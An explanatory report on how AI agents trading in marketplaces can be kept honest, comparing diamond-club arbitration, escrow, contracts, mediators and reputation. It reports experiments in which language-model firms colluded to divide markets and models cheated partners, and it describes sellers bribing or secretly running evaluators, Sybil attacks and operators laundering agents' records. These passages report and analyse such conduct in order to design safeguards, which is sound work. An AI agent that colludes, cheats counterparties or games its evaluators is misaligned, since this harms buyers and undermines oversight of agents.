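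Members agreed to take their disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, whom they elected from among themselves. Members filed about 150 complaints a year and settled most of them, so only 30 to 40 reached a judgment. The arbitrators had ten days after a hearing to decide and gave no reasons. They could order compensation, punitive damages or a donation to charity. They penalised false accusations as well as broken contracts. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, and the arbitrators made him apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

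If the loser paid within ten working days, the club officially kept the case secret. Otherwise it posted the loser's name and photograph on its premises and told the other diamond clubs, or bourses, in a world federation of twenty. Each bourse had promised to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. As with the law merchant's list, a trader who cheated and then paid kept a clean official record.

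The club's other penalties increased in steps. A committee could fine a member up to $1,000 or bar him from the trading hall for up to twenty days, and the arbitrators could suspend or expel a member who did not pay a judgment. They suspended members more often than they expelled them because, Bernstein explains, an expelled member may feel he has nothing left to lose and take the club to court. J has an upper limit in the law merchant model for a similar reason, since an offender has no reason to comply with a penalty greater than the value of staying in the trade.

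Dealers could also lose their place in the Jewish community, as well as their trade. Orthodox Jews had long dominated the business, and many of the club's rules resembled Jewish commercial law. The club automatically admitted members' widows and made it easier for members' children to join. It had a synagogue and a benevolent fund, and its committees visited sick members. When a member refused to pay, the arbitrators sometimes took him to a rabbinical court, which could ban him from taking part in the Jewish community. An operator whose agent is removed from a marketplace faces no comparable loss.

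Bernstein argues that a close community may be necessary to start such a system but not to keep it going. The trade was already spreading to Asia and becoming less uniform, and the federation was considering an international database of judgments. If Bernstein is right, AI agents could enforce a code through shared records without social ties between their operators, but such a system might be difficult to start.

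New York's courts supported the system. They would not hear a dispute that members had agreed to arbitrate, which stopped dealers from escaping the code. A dealer who won an arbitration could ask a court to confirm the award, giving it the force of a court judgment. The loser then owed another 15% for legal costs. Winners rarely had to do this, because the publicity would have badly damaged the loser's reputation. The courts also protected members from the arbitrators by cancelling awards reached through unfair procedures.

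Richman argues that the main advantage of private legal systems is that they can enforce agreements at lower cost, and that scholars have given them too much credit for cheap and expert verdicts. This matters for AI agents because software can make a verdict almost free without giving the loser any more reason to obey it. The diamond club could enforce its verdicts because it knew its members. An applicant needed two years in the trade, had his photograph displayed for ten days so that members could object, paid $5,000 to join, and then spent two years on probation. OKX's agent marketplace, by contrast, doesn't require a standard account.

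### Who writes the rules for AI agents

The diamond dealers elected their own judges, but AI agents mostly trade under rules that companies write for their customers. An operator that lists an agent on a marketplace accepts the marketplace owner's terms, which can define delivery and let the owner withhold payment during a dispute or suspend the seller. The owner may also have the best evidence if the agents' messages and files pass through its system. But suspension is a weak threat against an operator that can list another agent the same day.

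Card networks have a more developed code. If goods never arrive, the buyer's bank can reverse the payment under the network's rules. The seller can contest the reversal with evidence, and the network decides if the two banks can't agree. If the seller has disappeared, its bank must cover the loss, so banks have a reason to investigate sellers before accepting them. Banks also share a list of merchants whose accounts they have closed for misconduct, which works much like the photographs on the diamond club's wall. These rules are harder to apply when a buyer's agent had permission to spend but bought the wrong thing, because the seller may not be at fault.

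An agent that pays in digital dollars through x402 has no such protection by default. The basic protocol has no procedure for reversing a payment, so a refund depends on the seller's goodwill or a separate arrangement.

Operators can instead agree in advance to use an established arbitration body. Courts in most countries will enforce its awards under a 1958 treaty. But enforcement requires a known operator with property in one of those countries, and the arbitration fees would be far too high for small jobs.

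Some dispute schemes run on a blockchain and work without identifying the parties. In one of the best known, Kleros, a program holds the buyer's payment until jurors decide who should get it. People qualify as jurors by depositing the scheme's tokens, and the program selects jurors at random, with better odds for larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, while those in the minority lose part of their deposit. This rewards jurors for predicting each other's votes. Examining the evidence honestly is usually the best way to do that, but if most jurors are expected to favour a well-known seller, an honest dissenter loses money. A rich party could also buy enough tokens to have a good chance of judging its own case.

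Paying even three people to read an analysis costs more than eight cents, so human jurors suit only larger jobs. A language model could decide small disputes for less. In the tests described earlier, which called for general moral judgements, models were too forgiving of cheats and too harsh on traders who refused to deal with them. A detailed code would instead allow much narrower questions, such as whether a file arrived by noon with all the agreed columns. Models might answer these more reliably, and an ordinary program could answer some of them.

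### When the rule-maker serves itself

Even judges whom the traders elect can misuse a code. In the early 1980s the Diamond Dealers Club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially because he had told the press that dealers would sell to the devil. Bernstein reports that the real reason was a price list he published. Such lists told retailers roughly what stones were worth, which reduced the profits of the people who cut and sold them. The club also sued Rapaport for price-fixing and asked a Jewish court to ban him from the community until he stopped publishing.

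The campaign failed and led the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, to investigate the club, though the commission later dropped the case. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, and the club readmitted him in a settlement. He later became one of its arbitrators. Bernstein argues that the club could not drive him out of the industry because he had not broken any contracts, so other dealers learned nothing they valued from his expulsion.

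A club can ruin a member only if other traders cooperate, which gives members some protection from unfair rules, but a platform owner can close an account alone. Rapaport also had a court and a regulator to turn to, which suggests that private codes may need some outside check even where they enforce contracts well.

Rule-makers can also take advantage of traders while giving only honest verdicts. In the law merchant example, future trade is worth 9 × (1 − Q), where Q is the query fee. Honest trade continues as long as this value is at least 1, which is the extra gain from cheating. A judge with no competitors could therefore raise the fee from 0.1 to nearly 0.89 and take most of the gains from trade. Traders would still pay, because the alternative is no trade.

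Competition between judges would lower the fee but could also split the records. A merchant could cheat once at a smaller fair and return to Champagne with his right to trade there intact, which Milgrom and colleagues suggest helped Champagne keep its dominance. The diamond bourses avoided the problem by enforcing each other's judgments. Agent marketplaces could do the same, but each would have to share valuable records with its competitors and trust their judges. A marketplace owner that also sells through its own agents would be especially tempted to rule against rival sellers.

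### Rules in the prompt compared with rules that carry penalties

An operator or a marketplace can write a rule into an agent's instructions, or it can penalize the agent for breaking the rule. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each market had two products and two firms, both run by language models. The rule prohibited the firms from dividing the market, that is, each leaving one product mostly to the other so that both can earn more.

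The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three arrangements. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, their prompts included a fixed text prohibiting collusion. In the third, a program monitored output and market shares and applied published penalties. It began with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market for a few rounds. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines. Every round, the firms received a notice with their status and advice on how to return to good standing.

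The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The grade depended on how much each firm specialised in one product and how far a single firm dominated each product, compared with what two independent, self-interested firms would do.

| Result | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
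| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties reduced the average grade in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written prohibition had inconsistent effects. The grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

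Knowing the penalties did not always make the firms obey. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the law merchant model, a large enough judgment prevents all cheating, but the model assumes that the judge never misses a violation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a more realistic condition, which is that the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If a program catches only half of all violations, the penalty must be at least twice the gain.

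The experiment shows less about private ordering than its results might suggest, because the designers supplied the enforcer. They wrote the rules, built the program that detected violations, and adjusted its thresholds in pilot runs. They also tried several versions of the penalties and discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion, although the reported results come from new runs. The program could take fines directly from a firm's profits, and no firm could refuse to pay, bribe the program, or leave and return under another name. The program's power was more like that of a state or a platform owner than that of a judge whom traders obey to protect their reputations.

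The researchers' measure of collusion may also overstate the penalties' effect. The program looked for specialisation and dominance, the same features that determined the final grade, so a firm could improve its grade by staying just below the program's thresholds. Total profits were 16% lower with penalties than with no rule, which is consistent with real competition, but the fines may account for part of the fall. Firms with only the written prohibition received no notices about their conduct, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of regular feedback.

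Even so, the written prohibition's weak results give buyers good reason not to rely on honesty rules in a seller's prompt, which the seller's operator can delete at any time.

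## Binding contracts and mediators compared with reputation

A binding commitment is one that a trader either can't break or can break only by incurring a penalty that somebody already has the power to collect. For example, an agent's operator can hand money to a program that will pay the buyer if the agent cheats, and the operator can't take that money back. An honesty rule in the agent's prompt isn't binding, because the operator can delete it. A promise backed by reputation leaves the trader free to cheat today and relies on other traders to punish it later.

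Binding commitments can therefore keep traders honest where reputation fails, such as in a single trade between strangers, in a round that both sides know is the last, or when one side is about to leave the market. The Maghribi merchant's brother who gave up trade for alchemy had little reason to care about his reputation among merchants, but the risk of losing a deposit would still have given him a reason to deal honestly.

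### Four ways to bind a trader

A contract with automatic payments changes the payoffs of a game. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who cheats pays the other player 2.

| Gain to the side choosing the row | Other side is honest | Other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Cheat | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 (the two payments cancel) |

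Each side now earns one unit more by being honest than by cheating, whatever the other side does, so neither has to trust the other or think about later rounds. Any payment above 1, the extra gain from cheating, has this effect.

A mediator acts for everyone who delegates to it, following a plan published in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to be honest for both sides if both delegate, and to cheat for a side that delegates alone. If the other side delegates, a trader gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If the other side acts for itself, the mediator cheats it, as the trader would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting for oneself. If the mediator were honest for a lone delegator, the other side could cheat and collect 3. The mediator could instead cancel the trade when only one side delegates, but *Formal Mechanisms for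 Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a marketplace simulation, warns agents in their instructions that this may discourage use of the mediator.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), note that an agent must not be able to pretend to delegate and then act for itself. In trade, the goods and the money therefore have to pass through the mediator. When there are many traders, the treatment of outsiders also matters. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), point out that a mediator that punishes everyone who stays out leaves all agents badly off until they all join. Their Pareto mediator acts only when at least two agents delegate, and gives each of them at least what it would have got otherwise.

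In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until the seller has done the job. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that hires another to run a computation. The buyer locks its payment in a program on a blockchain, the seller submits a cryptographic proof that it has run the computation, and the program checks the proof and pays. Escrow also exists for jobs without such a proof, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes for the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a system for hiring agents. The buyer's x402 payment goes into a shared escrow program. If the job succeeds, the program pays the seller after deducting fees for the platform and for an evaluator who judges the work. If the job fails or expires, the program refunds the buyer.

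Escrow stops a seller from keeping the money without delivering, but it can let the buyer cheat. If the money returns to the buyer unless the buyer confirms delivery, a dishonest buyer can keep a good analysis and get its eight cents back. If the money stays locked until both sides confirm, the buyer can demand a discount for confirming. An evaluator that both sides can trust removes this problem.

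The fourth method is a deposit that the seller forfeits if caught cheating. As with a fine, if half of all cheating is detected, the deposit must be at least twice the gain from cheating. Unlike a fine, the deposit is already in hand, so nobody has to find the operator to collect it.

In the eight-cent bargain, sending junk earns the seller seven cents more than doing the job, so with the same 50% detection rate the deposit D must be at least 14 cents. The minimum is higher if a fraction f of honest jobs also lose their deposit by mistake. Cheating then adds only (0.5 − f)D to the seller's expected loss, so D must be at least 7/(0.5 − f) cents. At an error rate of one in sixteen, the deposit has to be 16 cents, and an honest seller loses its entire one-cent profit per job on average.

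One deposit also can't cover many jobs at once. A seller with 14 cents at stake could cheat ten thousand buyers in the same minute and lose only the 14 cents. To cover them all, it would have to lock up $1,400, which an established firm can afford more easily than an honest newcomer.

### The CoopEval experiments

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, compares contracts and mediators with reputation in four games where each player gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats. One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above.

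The public goods game was like the three-player game that Wei and colleagues studied, with a common pool that grows by half. Each player ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a player always gains by holding back. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor entrusts the money and the partner shares, each gets 10, but if the partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, each gets 4.

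In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller who expects the other to name 5 does best by naming 4, which earns 6. One who expects 4 does best by naming 3, and the same reasoning leads both sellers to name 2.

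The players ran on models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They repeated every combination of game, arrangement and models three times, and each model made 8,586 decisions. There were six arrangements:

- no mechanism, so that the models played the game once;
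- repetition with the same partners;
- reputation with a simpler record, in which partners changed at random every round and each player saw what its new partners had done recently;
- reputation with a fuller record, which added what those partners' earlier partners had done, and so on back;
- mediation;
- contracts.

Under repetition and reputation, the models saw the last three rounds and knew that after each round there was an 80% chance of another. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers ran a fixed 15 rounds and weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching it. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and all the players voted on the proposals. The winning design was used, though a contract took effect only if every player signed it.

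Tewolde and colleagues prove that four of these arrangements can support cooperation in theory. If a game has a stable outcome, such as universal cheating, and another outcome that is better for every player, the players can achieve the better payoffs in equilibrium through mediation or contracts. Repetition and reputation with full histories can also achieve this if play is likely enough to continue. In this kind of equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its plan at any point, even after someone has cheated.

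For reputation, the proof uses a version of simple standing. For records that go back only a few rounds, like those in the experiments, and for the simpler record, the researchers prove a weaker result, that no player gains by cheating first if the others carry out their threat to punish cheating. The others might not want to carry it out.

The theorem doesn't rule out universal cheating, which is still an equilibrium under every arrangement. With contracts, the players in this equilibrium refuse to sign. But once everyone has signed the contract used in the proof, cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do. Under reputation, each player has to keep guessing whether the others will respect the record.

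### How much cooperation each arrangement produced

The next table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the models achieved. At 0%, they earned as much as if everyone had cheated, and at 100%, as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
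| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, simpler record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts worked best on average, but repetition worked better in the trust game. Reputation with the simpler record recovered two-thirds of the gain in that game but did not help in the traveller's dilemma.

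The ranking of the two records is less certain than it appears from the averages. In further runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers varied the chance of another round and the number of visible rounds. The fuller record did better than the simpler one in two of the five settings, including the one in which players saw only two rounds back.

Mediation was less effective with weaker models. GPT-4o achieved 24% of the possible gain, while Claude and both versions of Gemini achieved 85% or more. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose partly at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

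Contracts were easier to follow once signed, but they could commit an agent to a bad deal. On average, Claude ended the public goods game with less than it would have had if nobody had contributed, although the margin of error was large. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The two versions of Gemini earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, probably because other players paid them under the contracts.

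One good design was often enough, because players could vote for any player's proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Contracts for the trust game were harder for the models to design. Of the contracts Claude proposed, 83% could support cooperation, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

The comparison favours contracts and mediators because the simulation made the payments and carried out the mediator's moves at no cost and without error. Under reputation, the models had to enforce cooperation themselves. The experiment therefore shows how well models can use a perfect enforcer, but agents in a real market would first have to find one.

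### The selection test

Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if operators kept switching to whichever model earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six models and calculated what each would earn against that mix. They then increased the shares of the models that earned more, reduced the shares of the others, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

With no mechanism, the models' share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2% because the more generous models earned less and died out. The share rose to 99% with repetition and to almost exactly 100% with mediation and contracts. Under these arrangements, the most successful models were mostly those that cooperated with each other, so competition between models doesn't have to make agents less honest.

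The researchers did not run this test for reputation. The test requires a figure for what each model earns against each combination of others, but under reputation a model keeps changing partners and its earnings depend on how the whole population has behaved. It is therefore unknown whether selection would shrink the gap between reputation and the other arrangements, as it did for repetition. In the experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, selection acted on agents with access to each other's records, and the results differed between models.

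### Little reward for a good record

In CoopEval, when a partner had cheated in the previous round, the models cheated it 80% to 100% of the time, so they used the record to punish. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent has little reason to build a good record if doing so brings no better treatment than having no record.

However, all the agents in this comparison started together, so partners without a history appeared only in the first round. By the time a partner had a record of cooperation, the agent deciding how to treat it might already have been cheated by others. Cooperation could therefore have fallen because agents grew to distrust everyone. An experiment in which newcomers arrived midway would help separate the two explanations.

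In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than the two versions of Gemini held back or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time. The models' written reasoning also suggests distrust. With the reputation mechanism, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations and almost never mentioned repaying cooperation.

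### Why gossip seemed to work better

Reputation did much better in ALIGN, the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where some models cooperated almost every time. But the headline figures exaggerate the difference because they come from the donation game, which CoopEval did not include. Both experiments included a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In that game, cooperation in ALIGN ranged from 17% to 100% and averaged 65% across eight models. The corresponding figures in CoopEval were 41% and 36%, which can be read as cooperation rates because the share of the gain equals the rate of cooperation in its version of the game. The rest of CoopEval's low average comes largely from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which ALIGN did not test.

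No experiment has tested the possible causes of the remaining gap one at a time, so they are partly conjecture. One is that CoopEval mixed different models, while each ALIGN population ran on a single model. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because mixed pairs still achieved 77% of the gain when they met repeatedly, but it may do more harm under reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, a few uncooperative agents could spoil everyone's dealings, and every player has to judge other players' disputes correctly.

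The form of the record may also matter. ALIGN agents read comments, such as a complaint that a donor's conduct was harmful. CoopEval agents read lists of moves labelled A0 and A1 with the points each player had received, and the fuller record nested one player's history inside another's. They had to work out which moves were honest and which were justified punishment. Most of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested cooperated much less when they could exchange only digits with no agreed meaning, which gives this explanation some support.

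Long histories could themselves reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) links longer recall to weaker cooperative intentions in language-model agents, and in CoopEval reputation worked slightly better when players saw only the last two rounds. But ALIGN agents cooperated even though they could read every earlier comment, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

Cooperation was also worth more in ALIGN. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the other player 2. The chance of another round was 0.8, so the other player's help in the next round was worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In ALIGN's donation game, it was worth 0.99 × 5, or almost 5. Both figures exceed the cost of 1, so cooperation was worthwhile in theory in both experiments, but agents in CoopEval needed to be more confident that others would reciprocate.

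The shorter horizon by itself explains less. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.5, their eight models still helped 66% of the time on average, compared with 86% at 0.99. In CoopEval, models with the simpler record cooperated less when another round was more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. This may be partly because a higher chance of continuing gives later rounds more weight in the average. If cooperation declined over time, the average would fall even if the models ignored the chance of another round.

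The prompts differed too. ALIGN described its agents as far-sighted and explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, while CoopEval only asked them to maximize their points. When Zhu and colleagues removed the explanation in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 70% to 14% with Kimi and from 17% to zero with LLaMA, but stayed at 100% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. The wording seems to matter mostly for weaker models, so it probably doesn't explain why stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 made so little use of reputation in CoopEval.

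The cause matters to an operator choosing between these methods. If the problem is raw records, a marketplace could easily improve matters by showing buyers a plain-language judgement of each seller. It can do little if the problem is a mix of models, because operators choose their own models.

### What a program can enforce

A contract of the CoopEval kind needs an enforcer with information about what each side did. In a simulated game, the enforcing program has this information because the players act through it. In trade, a program can check whether the buyer has paid and whether a file with the agreed number of rows and columns arrived by the deadline. It may also be able to check whether a computation followed the agreed steps.

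*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this approach further. The agent attaches a mathematical proof to each proposed action, and a separate program called the Airlock blocks the action unless the proof shows that it respects the contract. When the agent proves that it has reached the agreed goal, the program releases the escrow without anyone's approval. If the deadline passes first, it refunds the money. The rules hold even if the agent is hijacked, because the agent can act only through the Airlock.

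This kind of enforcement covers only what the parties can state precisely and the program can verify. The program could confirm that an analysis of shipping prices contains ten thousand rows and that its totals add up, but not that its conclusions are sensible. If the seller invented the prices, the program could detect this only by comparing them with a source both sides accept. It also can't determine whether the seller did its best on a hard question or wrote the least that would pass the checks.

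Escrow schemes such as ACP rely on an evaluator, often another agent, to judge quality. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that this means trusting the evaluator instead of the seller. A seller could bribe the evaluator to approve worthless work, or secretly run the evaluator itself. An attacker could also create many evaluators to raise the odds that one of them is chosen. The law merchant model left the same problem unsolved.

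A marketplace could require evaluators to put up deposits, but somebody would then have to decide when an evaluator had forfeited one. A second evaluator could check the first, but it would also need to be checked. At some point, the traders have to rely on a court, a platform owner, or the evaluator's concern for its own reputation.

Reputation may work better for evaluators than for sellers. A seller in the eight-cent bargain would pay less than eight cents to have one worthless file approved. An evaluator that earns a tenth of a cent per job and handles ten thousand jobs a day could lose its entire income of $10 a day if the bribe became known. Buyers would also have far fewer evaluators than sellers to watch. But a bribe is hard to detect when the evaluator's verdict is the only evidence of quality, and the threat of lost income would not deter an evaluator that could return under a new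 name.

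## Identity: what keeps a bad record attached to an agent

A bad record deters an operator only if it reduces the operator's later sales. That depends on three separate facts about the name an agent trades under: whether it lasts long enough for next month's buyers to look up this month's conduct, how hard it is to replace, and whether the software behind it stays the same.

A blockchain wallet's address lasts indefinitely, and so does the public record of every payment to it. But the owner can create another address in seconds at almost no cost, and can connect either one to any model. A permanent identifier therefore does little to stop a cheat who can abandon it for a new one.

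### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive in settings like online communities, where anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. They describe a woman who told an eating-disorder support group false stories about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she joined another.

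In their model, traders meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma from earlier in this report, with 1 subtracted from each payoff. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but nobody can distinguish a real newcomer from an old trader with a new name. If names were fixed, traders could keep each other honest by cheating only those who had broken the rules in the previous round. But when traders can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, and others will treat him honestly.

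The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". An established trader cheats a newcomer in its first round, the newcomer deals honestly anyway, and from then on other traders treat it as one of their own. With the original payoffs, the newcomer gets 0 in that round when it could have had 2. An established trader that is thinking of cheating then faces this choice:

| Choice | Gain this round | Gain next round |
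|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | 2 | 2 |
| Cheat, then return under a new name | 3 | 0 |

Later rounds are the same either way. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so the dues deter it if 2δ ≥ 1, meaning the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Two traders who can't change their names need the same minimum δ. The threshold in Friedman and Resnick's full model is somewhat higher, because newcomers sometimes meet each other and escape the dues.

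Every honest newcomer also loses 2. The established trader gains only 1, getting 3 instead of 2, so the other 1 is lost. Patient traders need less deterrence, so at δ = 0.9 cheating newcomers about 56% of the time is enough. When mistakes are rare and the market is large, the dues use up a fraction α/(2 − α) of the gains from trade, where α is the share of traders replaced each round. That is about 5% if a tenth of them are new and 11% if a fifth are.

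Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better. If traders distrusted newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, they would always distrust them, because in a large market somebody always cheats, if only by mistake. If all traders cheated forever after the first offence, one malicious trader could end all trade. Any workable rule has to leave established traders better off than newcomers, or established traders would cheat and start again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established traders. Starting newcomers on small orders wastes more, because it creates the gap by leaving profitable trade undone.

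Dues were common in early online trade. eBay sellers would wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and Magic card traders expected whoever lacked a reputation to post first. In the eight-cent bargain, a new seller could supply its first analysis free, at a cost of seven cents in production and one cent in lost profit. An established seller gains only seven extra cents by sending junk, so at a δ of 0.99 the prospect of doing another free job would deter it. An honest newcomer would need seven paid jobs to recover the production cost of its free one.

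However, one free job, like a single deposit, can't cover many orders at once. Buyers would have to limit how many orders a new name can take, or demand dues in proportion to that number.

An entry fee for each name is a more open form of dues, but the same fee does not deter everyone equally. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which traders stay for ten rounds on average and wealthy traders care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Honest trade is worth 1 per round, or 10 in total. To stop a wealthy trader from cheating for one extra unit, the fee must be more than 100, and no poor trader would pay that for a gain of 10. For agents, a fee large enough to deter a big firm could keep out hobbyists and small developers.

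### One operator with many names

An operator can also pose as many parties at once by creating many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. It can then review its own work, accuse a competitor under a hundred names, or fill a jury with its own identities. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed why this is so hard to prevent in a network of strangers.

Without a trusted agency to certify identities, a member can test other names itself or rely on names it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. A test must require something one party could not do for two names at once, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But a party with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as a thousand members. All the tests must also run at the same time, or one machine can solve the puzzles one after another.

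Vouching makes the problem worse. If a new name needs only ten members to vouch for it, an attacker that can pass as ten members can get any number of further names accepted. If members coordinate poorly, even a weak attacker in a network of 100 honest members can present a different name to each group of ten, one group at a time, and end up with ten accepted names. Douceur concludes that preventing such attacks without a central authority requires conditions that no large network can meet. Certification can work in principle, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that somebody must make sure each party gets only one certificate, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check.

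In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that if a marketplace doesn't block fake names, no symmetric scoring rule can make them useless. A rule is symmetric if a trader's score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so swapping two traders' names would swap their scores.

Suppose that Ann's agent ranks below Bob's. Ann creates a fake copy of every trader in the market, including Bob, and has the copies rate one another as the real traders do. The fake Bob has the same position among the copies as the real Bob has among the real traders. A symmetric rule must give them equal scores, so Ann controls an account that ranks level with Bob. She may not need a whole fake market, because *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can resist even attackers limited to one extra account. PageRank, Google's method for ranking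 web pages, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

Some asymmetric rules avoid the problem. They measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as traders the buyer already knows, and pass it outwards along ratings. Fake accounts can praise one another without limit, but trust reaches them only through the ratings that real traders have given the attacker. Under the "max-flow" rule, no fake account can score higher than its creator. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that many fake accounts can each get a respectable score, so together they may receive far more than the attacker ever earned.

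Under an asymmetric reputation system, an honest newcomer that no trusted trader has rated starts with nothing, much as it does when it has to pay dues. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), related defences that look for clusters of fake accounts assume that few links connect these accounts to honest ones. In a market of eight-cent jobs, an attacker could create many such links by doing a few hundred jobs honestly.

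### The argument that language models cannot support reputation

Easily replaced names were already a problem for reputation systems when only people used them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that AI agents pose a deeper problem, and that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to them. In their account, a reputation system informs buyers about a trader's likely conduct and punishes the trader for bad conduct. Both functions require the trader to persist, act consistently and meet others repeatedly. Both parties to a trade must remember what happened, and outsiders must be able to see it. A bad name must hurt the trader, a new one must be hard to get, and others must learn from the punishment.

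Hu and colleagues say people roughly meet these conditions because each has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personality states may not share memories. Courts have never settled whether responsibility lies with each personality or with the body they share.

Their case against agents rests on four premises. An agent is an assembly of interchangeable parts, its persona shifts, its memory is detachable, and anyone can copy it for almost nothing. From these they derive three ways to launder a record:

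- **Configuration swapping.** An operator keeps the name but changes the model, prompt or tools behind it.
- **Clean-slate laundering.** An operator abandons a damaged name and starts a fresh copy of the agent under another.
- **Fork laundering.** Somebody clones a trusted agent, modifies the clone, and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

Fork laundering is the least convincing of these. A clone with a new name has no record, so it gains only if buyers trust an agent because it behaves like others they know.

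The main reply to the whole argument is that reputation can work through the operator. The operator has a memory, a bank balance and the power to change the agent, and it loses sales when the agent gets a bad name. Firms already work this way. A restaurant can keep its good name after the cook leaves, because the owner will lose customers if the next cook is worse. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, which the owner can sell without customers noticing. In the legal comparison, the operator takes the place of the shared body.

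Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation ultimately rests on human bodies too, since shareholders lose money, employees lose jobs and executives can go to prison. This concedes much of the point, because an agent with a human operator has the same kind of backing, although the operator is less likely to go to prison.

### Testing the four premises

Changing an agent's model, prompt or tools can make its past results a poor guide to how the new version will perform. It has less effect on the operator's incentive to choose well, because the operator still bears the loss when customers leave. However, the operator may not know about a change, because model providers sometimes update their models without notice.

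An operator can also exploit a good name by swapping an agent's parts. Suppose the seller of eight-cent analyses switches to a cheaper model that cuts its costs from seven cents to two. It now earns six cents per job instead of one, until buyers notice and leave for good. At a δ of 0.99 per job, the honest business is worth 100 cents. If buyers notice after ten jobs, the swap brings in only about 57 cents. It earns more than honest business if they take 19 jobs or more. The operator therefore has reason not to swap if records quickly show a fall in quality.

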